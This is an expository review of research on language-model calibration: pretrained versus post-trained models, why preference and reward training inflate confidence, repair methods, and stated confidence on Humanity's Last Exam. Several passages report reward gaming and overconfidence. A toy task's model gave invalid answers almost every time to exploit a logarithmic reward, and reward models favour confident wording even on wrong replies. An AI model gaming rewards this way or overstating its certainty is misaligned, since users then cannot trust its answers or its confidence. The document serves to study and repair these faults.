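Nearly all the pretrained models were well calibrated when they answered in a word, a phrase or a single sentence. This held even for models with a billion parameters or fewer, and on SimpleQA, whose questions were chosen to be hard for much stronger models. Nakkiran and colleagues used accuracy as a stand-in for scale, since developers often don't disclose training details, and found no correlation between a pretrained model's accuracy and its calibration error. One exception was the smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 0.5 billion parameters, which had a high calibration error when it answered GSM8K questions in full sentences.

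Writing out a chain of thought on the maths problems broke the pattern and made pretrained models underconfident. If 30 of 50 chains reach the right answer and the other 20 scatter among different wrong ones, the model's confidence is 60%, but its most common answer is right. If that happens on nearly every question, taking the most common answer gives close to 100% accuracy, so the model looks badly underconfident.

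Nakkiran and colleagues note that their result on size differs from the earlier multiple-choice findings. Both can be right, because a lettered exam also tests whether a model can match an option to its letter. Small models may do this poorly even when their probabilities for the answers themselves are well calibrated. The strong effects of format in the Anthropic study fit this explanation, though none of these experiments tests it separately.

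### Long passages

A model can be calibrated on each next token of human writing and still go astray in its own. Every token it writes becomes part of the context for the next, so small errors can build up. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, measured this by comparing two averages:

$$\text{error} = \bigl|\,\text{average of } {-\log p} \text{ on the model's text} \;-\; \text{average of } {-\log p} \text{ on human text}\,\bigr|,$$

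where *p* is the probability the model gives to each token. The first average is the entropy of the model's output, or how uncertain it is as it writes. The second is its log loss, or how badly it predicts what people actually wrote. If entropy is too high, the text tends to become incoherent, and if it is too low, the text tends to repeat itself.

Cao and colleagues gave pretrained models the first 128 tokens of Wikipedia passages, short stories and programming solutions, and let them continue for up to 1,024 tokens. The loss on human text stayed flat or fell slightly along the passage, while the entropy of the models' own text kept rising. For Wikipedia passages and stories, entropy rose at similar rates in large and small models.

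To explain this, Cao and colleagues imagine a model that derails whenever it writes an item it saw only once in training. The chance of this is the share seen once, the same quantity that sets Kalai and Vempala's lower bound on hallucination. If the *i*-th most common item has a frequency proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$, then after *m* training examples the share is roughly proportional to

$$m^{1/\alpha - 1}.$$

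With α = 1.5, the share falls as $m^{-1/3}$, so a thousand times more data makes it ten times smaller. When α is close to 1, as in most human text, the exponent is close to zero because new rare items keep appearing.

The fitted exponents, which describe how the error changes with model size, are roughly in line with this:

| Text | α | Predicted exponent | Llama 2 and Pythia | Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 |
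|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.92 | +0.09 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Stories | 1.11 | −0.10 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Programming solutions | 1.5 | −0.33 | about −0.2 | about −0.35 |

With an exponent of −0.13, increasing model size from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters cuts the error roughly in half. With −0.35, the same increase cuts it by more than 80%. With −0.10, reducing the error tenfold would take ten billion times as much data. The newer families scale better, and Cao and colleagues speculate that this is due to a late phase of pretraining on cleaner, less varied text. They acknowledge that three datasets are too few to establish the link with rare items. The two datasets with similar α gave similar results.

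This measure gives a reason to doubt that good calibration on one-line answers extends to a page of text, although it does not test whether any statement is true. Developers can suppress the drift by excluding unlikely tokens or by post-training, but in these experiments lower entropy came with a higher loss on human text, a sign of less varied output.

### Larger models with worse calibration

Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *A Close Look into the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Anthropic's. They further trained two older models, T5 (up to 3 billion parameters) and RoBERTa, on tasks such as classifying the sentiment of a review or the topic of a question. Larger models were consistently more confident in their wrong answers. After accuracy stopped improving with size, confidence and ECE kept rising. One T5 model was right 86.5%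 of the time on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, and its average confidence when wrong was 84%. On a harder version of the task, it was right only 31% of the time, with an average confidence of 86%.

Chen and colleagues argue that this problem did not show up on BIG-bench because its tasks were so hard that accuracy was still improving. That may be part of the explanation, but the training also differed. Their models made repeated passes over small labeled datasets, where low training loss is a poor guide to calibration on new data. The result is therefore more a warning about fine-tuning than evidence about pretrained models.

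Rising confidence in wrong answers is also weaker evidence of worsening calibration than it seems. A perfectly calibrated model that gives every answer 60% confidence is right 60% of the time, and its confidence when wrong is 60%. A better model that is 90% confident and 90% right is also perfectly calibrated, but its confidence when wrong is 90%. Both models have an ECE of zero, so this effect can't explain the rise in ECE.

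More recent figures from Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues do concern models straight from pretraining. On MMLU, two families improved slightly with size and one got worse:

| Pretrained model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 0.066 | 0.171 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 0.057 | 0.123 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 0.043 | 0.171 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 0.040 | 0.114 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 0.062 | 0.197 |
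| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 0.103 | 0.142 |

The larger Gemma model has the worst ECE of the six, but a much better Brier score than the smaller Gemma model because it is right far more often. The P(True) results are similarly split, with ECE falling from 0.191 in the smaller Llama model to 0.027 in the larger one, but rising from 0.021 to 0.043 in the Gemma models. Two sizes per family are too few to fit a trend, but they show that a larger pretrained model is not always better calibrated, even on the kind of test where size seemed to help most.

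### The untested frontier

Outside researchers can't run these experiments on the strongest models, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google offer Claude, GPT and Gemini only after post-training, which can change the probabilities substantially. The question-answering tests above stop at 72 billion parameters. Since even very small pretrained models were calibrated on short answers, it would be surprising if the largest were not, but this is an extrapolation, and the Gemma result is a reason for caution. The companies could check, as Anthropic did for its own pretrained models in 2022 and OpenAI did for GPT-4 in 2023.

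## Experiments that compare a model before and after post-training

Pretrained models may be fairly well calibrated on short answers, but the public uses assistants, which have been post-trained. Researchers who tested the same model before and after post-training have mostly found that the assistant answers more questions correctly but is much worse calibrated. They disagree about which part of post-training worsens calibration. It is also unclear how much of the model's information about its own uncertainty is lost in post-training, and how much remains but no longer shows in the token probabilities.

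### The GPT-4 plots

The best-known comparison is a pair of reliability diagrams in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. Both use the same subset of MMLU and take the probability of each answer letter as the model's confidence. The post-trained model's plot strays further from the diagonal at confidences of 60–90% than at 10–40%. In its announcement of the model, *GPT-4*, OpenAI described the base model as "highly calibrated" and acknowledged that post-training reduced its calibration.

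The two plots show the model only before and after post-training, so they cannot show which step caused the change. They also cover only single-letter answers to exam questions, not how sure the assistant sounds when it writes a reply.

Post-training made GPT-4's token probabilities a worse guide to whether its answers were correct, but this does not show that it made the model less truthful. On TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, the base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5, while the post-trained model did far better.

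Calibration can also worsen during a model's post-training and still improve from one generation to the next. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compares GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. When GPT-4 gave its chosen option a probability of about 96%, it was right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at a similar probability.

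### Six open models, with and without the chat format

Assistants normally receive a conversation in a chat template, a fixed layout that marks which text comes from the user and which from the assistant. Earlier studies had tested tuned models only in this format, so the format might have caused the overconfidence. To separate the effects of tuning and format, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave MMLU questions to the base and tuned versions of six open models. They tested each tuned version both in its template and with the plain prompt they used for the base model.

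| Model | ECE, base | ECE, tuned, plain prompt | ECE, tuned, chat template | Calibration penalty | Wrong answers, tuned, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | +0.100 | 30.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | +0.052 | 20.7% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | +0.199 | 27.0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | +0.098 | 16.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | +0.360 | 41.9% |
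| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | +0.143 | 25.5% |

(The penalty is the chat-template figure minus the base figure, calculated before rounding.)

All six models became more accurate and worse calibrated. Training alone raised ECE by 0.131 on average and the template added 0.027, but in the two Llama models the template accounts for about half of the increase. The Brier score also got worse in every model, despite the higher accuracy.

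Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe scoring the model's confidence in all four options, but their published Brier scores look more like scores for the chosen option alone. They report 0.416 for the smaller tuned Gemma model, which gets 58% of questions right. At that accuracy, the highest possible score for four probabilities that sum to at most 1 is about 0.35.

On that reading, the last column of the table gives a rough ceiling on ECE, because a model that is 100% confident in every answer has an ECE equal to its share of wrong answers. The tuned Gemma models are almost at this ceiling, so they must put nearly all their probability on whichever letter they pick.

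### Model size and model family

The penalty shrinks with size in each family, by about half in Llama and Qwen and by 60% in Gemma. Most of this probably reflects the larger models having fewer wrong answers to be overconfident about. As a share of the error rate, the tuned ECE hardly changes with size: 54% and 53% in the two Llama models, 89% and 82% in Qwen, and 101% and 96% in Gemma. (It can slightly exceed 100% because ECE also counts any underconfident bins.)

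*Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting* (He, Cui and colleagues, 2023) compared Llama models of 7 to 70 billion parameters with their tuned versions, Vicuna and Llama-2-Chat, on seven tasks. The tuned models had a higher expected calibration error at every size. As size increased, the accuracy gap between base and tuned models shrank or reversed, but the calibration gap remained large.

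The penalty is larger in the two families from 2025 than in Llama 3.1, which dates from 2024, but this is not enough to establish that the penalty is growing. Each family comes from a different company with its own data and training methods, so the effect of the year can't be separated from the effect of the company. The penalties of the small Gemma and Qwen models, both from 2025, differ by more than those of the small Qwen and Llama models. The small models in the newer families also have half as many parameters as the small Llama model, which would tend to raise their penalties anyway. A better test would follow one developer through several generations, comparing the base and tuned versions of each.

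### Answers in the assistant's own turn

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also asked the models how confident they were, using P(True), a percentage, and a seven-step scale from "very low" to "very high". They put each of the four options into the conversation in turn, either as the assistant's reply or as part of the user's message.

The models were more confident in an option when it appeared as their own reply than when it appeared as the user's. The average difference was 15.8 percentage points for P(True), 18.1 for stated percentages and 26.8 for the verbal scale. Since only one of the four options can be right, a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, the total averaged between 198% and 315% for the assistant's answers and between 135% and 243% for the user's.

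Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues use the term "ownership bias" for a model's tendency to be more confident in its own answers than in the user's. They found it on maths problems, TruthfulQA and MMLU questions without listed options. They also found it in OpenAI's GPT-5.2, whose confidence differed by 8 to 22 points. Sycophancy would have the opposite effect, making a model more confident in the user's answer.

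The proposed explanation is that the model implicitly trusts its own process and assumes it would not have given an answer it doubted. In the multiple-choice test, however, at least three of the four "own" answers were ones the model had not chosen. Two of the prompts also changed "the answer" to "your answer" when the answer's position changed. The effect is large and consistent, but it may come more from how an assistant's turn normally reads than from trust in a reasoning process.

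### What in post-training raises confidence

Zhu and colleagues tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on equal-sized samples from two collections of instructions and replies. An OpenAI model generated one, Alpaca, from 175 starting tasks, and volunteers wrote the other, OpenAssistant. Alpaca harmed calibration more, and the harm generally grew with each pass over the data. Zhu and colleagues suspect Alpaca did more harm because its examples are too alike. Training only a small set of added parameters, a method known as LoRA, did much less harm.

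Reinforcement learning from preferences, with GPT-4 in place of human raters, caused no significant further loss of calibration. This is only weak evidence against blaming preference training alone, because Zhu and colleagues used the gentler LoRA method for this stage and started from a model that fine-tuning on Alpaca had already made overconfident.

He and colleagues isolated what a model learns from such examples. They tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama model to judge whether two questions were duplicates, with answers in the form "(A)", then tested it on MMLU. When they trained it only to produce the opening bracket, it learned the format and stayed about as well calibrated as the base model given solved examples. When they trained it on the letter, it became overconfident. Post-training could therefore, in principle, teach a model how to format its answers without changing its confidence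 in them. He and colleagues regard this as a proof of concept, because format and answer can't be cleanly separated in a free-form reply.

Fine-tuning does not always hurt calibration. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) compares three models that answer questions about images, each before and after its final fine-tuning. Calibration improved on more question sets than it worsened on. The "before" versions were already partway through their training on images, so this is not quite the same comparison.

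Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model: the base model, one tuned on example answers, and one tuned further with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. Only the DPO version was significantly miscalibrated. This fits their theory, since DPO does not use the pretraining loss. The result is also compatible with Zhu and colleagues' finding that tuning on example answers harmed calibration, because they trained their model repeatedly on a small, uniform dataset.

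Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, attribute the damage to "preference collapse". Suppose 70% of people prefer reply A to reply B. A model could reflect this by giving A 70% of the probability that the two replies share, but preference training tends to give A nearly all of it. The usual loss on one comparison helps explain why:

$$\text{loss} = -\ln \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}},$$

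where *d* measures how strongly the model favors the preferred reply. If ten people judged the same pair and split seven to three, the average loss would be lowest at the *d* that corresponds to 70%. With a single judgment per pair, the loss keeps falling as *d* grows, so nothing in it tells the model to stop.

Xiao and colleagues argue that collapsed preferences carry over to multiple-choice exams, where the model gives most of its probability to one letter whether or not that answer is correct. The tuned models they studied had expected calibration errors (ECEs) between 14% and 20%. These results are consistent with their argument, but the link between collapsed preferences and collapsed exam answers is an inference.

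**Reward models that favor confident wording.** In RLHF, a separate reward model learns from human comparisons and scores the assistant's replies during training. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) showed reward models two copies of the same reply from a standard set of comparisons, one with a random confidence score from 7 to 10 and the other with a score from 0 to 3. The reward models consistently preferred the copy with the high score, even for replies that human raters had rejected. This is the most direct evidence for any of the proposed causes, because only the stated confidence differed.

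A smaller test in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how the OpenAssistant project's reward model scores different ways of wording a statement. Plain statements averaged 4.03, statements with expressions of certainty 0.82, and hedged statements −1.86. Training with this reward model therefore encourages an assistant to state things plainly rather than emphasize its certainty. Readers may treat the two much alike, since people in the same study relied on plain statements 86% of the time and on those expressing certainty 89%.

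**Right-or-wrong rewards.** Training on automatically checked answers creates a similar pressure without any human preferences. Suppose a model estimates that answer A has an 80% chance of being right and B a 20% chance. If it answers A 80% of the time and B the rest, its expected reward is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, compared with 0.8 if it always answers A. Training therefore pushes the probability that the model answers A towards 100%, even when its original estimate was correct. The before-and-after studies above do not isolate this cause, which matters more as this kind of training becomes common.

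Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense add an institutional explanation: developers optimize what they measure, and they rarely measure calibration.

### Choosing an option and being sure of it

The last example also suggests an objection to most of these results. A helpful assistant that puts the chance of A at 80% should answer A every time, or perhaps "probably A", rather than answer B one time in five. Measured by its token probabilities, it would then have 100% confidence and 80% accuracy, for a calibration error of 0.20. A base model's probabilities describe what text is likely to come next, which on an exam is close to what the right answer is, whereas a tuned model's probabilities describe what the assistant will write. A tuned model may therefore look badly miscalibrated by this measure and still contain an accurate estimate of its uncertainty.

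Kadavath and colleagues found that an assistant they had trained with RLHF looked very miscalibrated, but that changing its temperature largely fixed the problem on several tests. This common correction divides the logarithms of the model's probabilities by a number *T*, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. They used a single value, *T* = 2.5, which turns a split of 97% to 3% into 80% to 20%. Because the same temperature applied to every question, it could not have added information about which questions were hard. The model's probabilities must already have contained that information, squeezed towards the top of the scale.

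This supports the objection, at least for a model from 2022. Kadavath et al. warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature could not repair. He et al. found that a temperature of 2.5 also worked fairly well on the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2-Chat, but that the best temperature varied widely between tasks. Fitting the temperature to five solved examples per task was unreliable and sometimes made calibration worse. *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (Xie, Chen et al., 2024) describes a method trained to predict a separate temperature for each token. It improved calibration by 10–50% over earlier methods on three tests.

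Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did not report a temperature correction, so their figures don't show whether the tuned Gemma models' near-100% probabilities still differ between surer answers and guesses.

Changing the temperature does not help a reader who sees only the model's text and not its probabilities. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, models still preferred expressions of certainty to hedges at the maximum temperature.

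Asking for a number avoids the objection, because an assistant that is 80% sure can write "80%". *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) reported that tuned models were better calibrated when they stated their confidence than when researchers read it from token probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did not find this. For tuned models in the chat template, the average ECE was 0.220 from token probabilities, 0.608 from stated percentages and 0.501 from the verbal scale.

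The two findings conflict less than they appear to, because Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about all four options, three of which are always wrong. A model that says 90% every time has an ECE of 0.65 on that test, since only a quarter of the options are right. If the researchers asked only about the option the model chose, and it chose correctly 73% of the time, its ECE would be 0.17. Their test shows that tuned models state high confidence in almost any answer they are given, which is a real fault, but it does not measure how well calibrated stated confidence is on models' own answers.

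Leng and colleagues tested the objection more fairly by asking models to rate their own answers from 0 to 10 before and after RLHF. Models tuned only on examples gave a wide range of ratings, while models with preference training mostly gave high ones. Across six question sets, standard reinforcement learning generally raised accuracy, but it also raised ECE and lowered AUROC, so the ratings became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Some of the drop in AUROC may come from ties, since many answers now share the same high rating. The objection therefore explains part of the penalty in token probabilities, but not why models also overstate their confidence in words.

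### Repairs

The easiest fix uses the ownership bias by showing the model its own answer as if the user had written it, then asking how likely it is to be right. In Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' tests, this cut the average ECE from 0.288 to 0.190 for P(True), from 0.608 to 0.429 for percentages, and from 0.501 to 0.240 for the verbal scale. The verbal-scale result is better than the base models' 0.340. Most of the options were wrong, so anything that lowered confidence overall would have produced some of the gain. However, calibration also improved on questions without listed options.

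Other methods use the base model to calibrate the tuned one. A method by He and colleagues chooses the temperature that brings the tuned model's probabilities closest to those of its base model, which requires no labeled answers. Of the methods they compared on Llama-2-Chat, it was the only one that improved calibration on all seven tasks. Disagreement-Aware Confidence Alignment, a 2025 method by Luo and colleagues, also uses the base model without labeled data. Disagreement matters because when the two models choose different answers, the base model's confidence does not apply to the tuned model's answer. *DiCal* (2026) describes another method that uses disagreement and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. It includes a warning that better calibration may lead users to trust answers that are still wrong. All these methods need access to a base model, so outsiders cannot use them on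 Claude, GPT or Gemini.

Xiao and colleagues instead tuned the finished assistant further on exam questions from the relevant field. This reduced ECE from 14–20% to between 2.4% and 6.5% without reducing accuracy. They argue that any type of model has a highest accuracy it can reach with perfect calibration, and that further gains in accuracy worsen calibration. To limit this effect, they group answers by confidence during training and move each group's confidence towards its observed accuracy. If answers with 80–90% confidence are right 65% of the time, the training lowers their confidence towards 65%.

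Leng and colleagues tried to remove the cause. In one version, they retrained the reward model to prefer high confidence on replies that raters had chosen and low confidence on replies they had rejected. On GSM8K maths problems, this reduced the ECE of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model by 6.4 points compared with standard reinforcement learning, and raised accuracy by 2.7 points. In the other version, they left the reward model alone and adjusted its score:

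$$\text{new reward} = r + 2\,(r - \bar r)\,(s - 0.5),$$

where *r* is the score for the reply without its confidence statement, $\bar r$ is a running average of such scores, and *s* is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. High confidence then earns extra reward on better-than-average replies and loses it on worse ones. Both versions use human preference as a stand-in for truth, so they would reward confidence in a popular mistake.

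When the correct answer is available, the reward can score confidence directly. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), by Damani and colleagues, proposes such a method. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets it out, the model gives an answer and a confidence *q*, and receives

$$R = y - (q - y)^2,$$

where *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is highest when *q* = *p*, and it then equals *p*². The model therefore gains both by being honest about its confidence and by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

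The choice of scoring rule matters a great deal. A logarithmic penalty also makes honesty the best policy for a given answer, but an honest model then expects

$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p),$$

which is negative whenever *p* is below about 65%. On hard questions, the model does better to give an answer it knows is wrong, with a confidence of zero, and collect a reward of zero. This is what happened in a toy prediction task. With the squared penalty, the model reached 34.4% accuracy and an ECE of 0.02. With the logarithmic one, it gave an invalid answer almost every time, and its ECE was a perfect 0.00 with an accuracy of zero.

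*Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues, May 2026) uses "calibration" in a different sense, to mean that a model's random choices follow a requested distribution. For example, if a model is asked many times for a random number from a bell curve, its answers should form that curve, but current models tend to repeat a few numbers. Baldelli and colleagues trained small add-ons for 12 tuned models on prompts of this kind. The typical error fell by a factor of two to four on types of distribution that were not in the training data. When asked for a random city or animal, the models also spread their probability over 10 to 100 times as many first tokens. Some models became worse at other tasks, especially arithmetic. A modest amount of training can therefore widen a tuned model's narrow output probabilities again, but Baldelli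 and colleagues did not test whether it also brings the models' confidence in factual answers closer to their accuracy.

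## Stated confidence across successive chat models

Outsiders can't measure a calibration penalty for Claude, GPT or Gemini, but they can ask each new model how sure it is of its answers. On one very hard exam, the calibration error of this stated confidence has fallen by roughly half since 2024. Most of the drop comes from newer models getting more questions right, and much less from models lowering their confidence.

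### Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam in January 2025. Their 2026 *Nature* paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, reports that nearly 1,000 experts contributed to the exam's 2,500 questions, 41% of which are on mathematics. One question is how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. The organizers considered a question only if several leading models had failed it, and human experts then reviewed it.

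The prompt asks for an explanation, a short final answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. It doesn't offer the option of declining, so a low number is the natural way to express doubt. A separate model, OpenAI's o3-mini, checks the answer against the key. The leaderboard on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* page then reports each model's accuracy and its root mean square (RMS) calibration error:

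$$\text{RMS error} = \sqrt{\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl(\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\bigr)^2}.$$

The symbols are the same as in the formula for ECE. Squaring gives large gaps more weight, so with the same bins the RMS error is never lower than the ECE.

| Developer | Model | Year | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy + error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 2024 | 2.7% | 89 | 92 |
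| | o1 | 2024 | 8.0% | 83 | 91 |
| | o3 | 2025 | 20.3% | 34 | 54 |
| | GPT-5 | 2025 | 25.3% | 50 | 75 |
| | GPT-5 Pro | 2025 | 31.6% | 49 | 81 |
| | GPT-5.4 Pro | 2026 | 44.3% | 38 | 82 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | 4.1% | 84 | 88 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4 | 2025 | 7.8% | 75 | 83 |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 34.4% | 46 | 80 |
| | Claude Opus 4.7 | 2026 | 36.2% | 47 | 83 |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2024 | 4.6% | 88 | 93 |
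| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 21.6% | 72 | 94 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2026 | 46.4% | 51 | 97 |

The leaderboard also lists the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, at 46.1% accuracy, but gives no calibration error for it.

### How accuracy alone lowers the error

Suppose a model states 90% confidence in every answer but gets only 5% of them right. Its calibration error is 85 points. If its successor also states 90% every time but gets 45% right, the error falls to 45 points, and at 80% accuracy it would be only 10. The stated confidence still wouldn't help users spot wrong answers, because it is the same for every answer.

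The last column of the table helps to show how much of this has happened. When a model is overconfident throughout, its calibration error is close to its average confidence minus its accuracy, so adding the accuracy back gives a rough estimate of the average confidence. Han, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI’s o3 and o4-mini?*, published the actual average for four models, and the estimate is within three points each time. (It is slightly too low for all four. The formula doesn't allow that, so Scale's calculation may leave out a few answers, but the difference is too small to affect the trend.)

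On this estimate, Google's models have not become less confident. Gemini 3.1 Pro's calibration error is 37 points lower than Gemini 1.5 Pro's, but its accuracy is 42 points higher, so its average confidence is probably higher too. If Gemini 3.1 Pro had stated 100% confidence in every answer, with the same accuracy, its calibration error would have been 54 instead of 51.

Stated confidence fell somewhat in the other two developers' models. Higher accuracy accounts for about four fifths of the fall in error between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 Pro, and nearly nine tenths between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.7. Most of the drop in confidence in Anthropic's models had already happened by Claude Sonnet 4, which still got only 7.8% of the questions right.

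The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* lists miscalibration on this exam as one of six tests averaged into the center's Risk Index, where lower scores count as safer. A developer could improve its score on that component just by training a more knowledgeable model whose stated confidence in its wrong answers is as high as the previous model's.

### A comparison with random numbers

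o3 is the odd one out in the table. Its error was less than half of o1's, and its estimated confidence was far lower than that of any other model listed. Han and colleagues wanted to know whether it was really better calibrated, so they kept each model's answers but replaced its confidence scores with random numbers from 0 to 100.

| Model | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | Calibration error | Error with random confidence |
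|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 8.0% | 93% | 83 | 45 |
| o3-mini (text-only questions) | 13.4% | 96% | 80 | 42 |
| o4-mini | 18.1% | 77% | 57 | 39 |
| o3 | 20.3% | 55% | 34 | 36 |

Compared with random numbers, three of the four models did much worse and o3 did not do significantly better. The random scores contain no information about the answers, yet their error falls from 45 to 36 down the table because the models below o1 got more questions right. When Han and colleagues plotted o3's accuracy against its stated confidence, they saw no strong relationship. The model's confidence scores were spread almost evenly over the whole range, which lowered their average without indicating which answers to trust.

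The same comparison is possible for newer models. If confidence is random and a model's accuracy is *a*, the expected error is

$$\sqrt{\int_0^1 (c-a)^2\,dc} = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{12} + \bigl(\tfrac{1}{2}-a\bigr)^2}.$$

By this formula, picking confidence at random would give a calibration error of about 29 points at the accuracy of GPT-5.4 Pro or Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 32 at that of Claude Opus 4.7. Their actual errors were 38, 51 and 47, so all three did worse than random. (The baselines that Han and colleagues published are four to six points lower than the formula gives, which would make the comparison slightly worse for the models.) The best-calibrated entry on the leaderboard gets 46.5% of questions right with an error of 20, so much better calibration is possible at this level of accuracy.

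A model's stated confidence can be useful even if its calibration error is high. Claude Opus 4.7 could be overconfident throughout and still state higher confidence for its right answers than for its wrong ones, and users could then learn to adjust for the overconfidence. AUROC would measure how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, but the leaderboard doesn't publish it.

### Confidence on easy questions

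A model can also lower its calibration error on a hard exam by expressing more doubt about everything. Han and colleagues checked for this with the simple maths problems in GSM8K, on which all four models got 96% or 97% right. The models' ranking by calibration error reversed on these problems. o1 and o3-mini stated an average confidence of 100% and had an error of 4 points, while o4-mini stated 99% and had an error of 3. o3 stated only 84% and had an error of 24.

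OpenAI's o3 was underconfident on easy questions and overconfident on hard ones. Its successor, GPT-5, has a higher calibration error on Humanity's Last Exam, but that alone doesn't show that calibration got worse, because o3's lower error came partly from a general caution that made it underconfident on easy questions.

All four models stated less confidence on the hard exam than on the easy problems, and the newer two, o4-mini and o3, adjusted more. o1's average confidence fell by 7 points while its accuracy fell by 88. o4-mini's confidence fell by 22 points and its accuracy by 79, while o3's confidence fell by 29 points and its accuracy by 76. The newer models still adjust much too little, but they respond to difficulty better than the older ones, and higher accuracy can't explain that improvement.

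The result also depends on the wording of the prompt. When Han and colleagues asked the models to explain their confidence as well as their answers, o3's average confidence on GSM8K rose from 84% to 90% and its error dropped from 24 to 9 points, with almost no change in accuracy. o3 did not provide the explanations. The other models' errors did not change. Because a change in the prompt moved one model's error by 15 points, a difference of a point or two, such as the one between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, means very little.

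### Reasoning and confidence

Comparisons between OpenAI's models don't show that reasoning consistently helps a model judge its own answers, even though it lets the model check its work before stating its confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, o1 has almost the same estimated average confidence as GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length as o1 does. The average confidence of o3-mini and o3 differs by 41 points although both reason, so something else in their training probably accounts for the difference.

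The *Nature* paper examines the length of reasoning only in relation to accuracy. Across several reasoning models, accuracy rose steadily with each doubling of output length, up to about 16,000 tokens, and then declined. If stated confidence stayed constant, calibration error would fall and then rise with length, for reasons unrelated to self-knowledge. The accuracy curve is also hard to interpret because models may write more on the questions they find hardest. To isolate the effect of reasoning on confidence, researchers have to vary how much the same model reasons on the same questions.

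### How the choice of questions affects the trend

The organizers discarded questions that the models answered correctly, which made the models of 2024 look worse calibrated than they were. A perfectly calibrated model that answers 1,000 questions with 60% confidence gets 600 right. If the organizers discard those 600, its confidence on the remaining 400 is still 60% but its accuracy is zero, so its calibration error is 60 points. In practice, the models got a few of the remaining questions right when they tried again, which the *Nature* paper attributes to randomness in their output.

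Later models were not used in the screening, so no question was removed because one of them answered it correctly, though they may get many of the same questions wrong as the older models. Some of the drop in calibration error after 2024 is therefore due to the design of the exam, and the published results don't show how much. Developers have also had access to the public questions since the release, so the *Nature* paper lists newer models separately. If a developer trained on the questions, even by accident, its model's accuracy would rise and its calibration error would probably fall. The organizers keep a private set of questions to detect this, but Scale Labs does not report any model's performance on it.

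Mistakes in the answer key have the opposite effect, because a model that gives the true answer with high confidence is marked wrong and counts as overconfident. The research organization FutureHouse estimated in July 2025 that about 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong, and the exam's organizers partly replicated this. Chemistry and biology make up 18% of the exam, so if the estimate held for all of those questions, about 5% of the whole key would be wrong. That would account for only a small part of a 50-point calibration error but a large part of a 10-point one.

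The organizers have since corrected and replaced questions in a separate version, HLE-Rolling. In September 2026 they launched HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions, on which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 gets 80.2% right and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 72.2%. At that accuracy, a model that stated 90% confidence in every answer would have a calibration error of only 10 to 18 points. High scores leave little room for overconfidence, so calibration on this exam will look better as scores rise, whether or not the models have learned to recognize their mistakes.

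### Two kinds of confidence on SimpleQA

OpenAI's SimpleQA experiments from 2024 are older and smaller, but they measure confidence in two ways on the same short factual questions. Wei and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o1-preview and o1-mini, first asking each model for its best guess and a percentage confidence. Accuracy rose with stated confidence in all four models, but all four consistently overstated their confidence. GPT-4o was better calibrated than the smaller GPT-4o mini, and o1-preview was better calibrated than the smaller o1-mini. These comparisons are between models of different sizes from about the same time, so they are only indirect evidence about successive generations.

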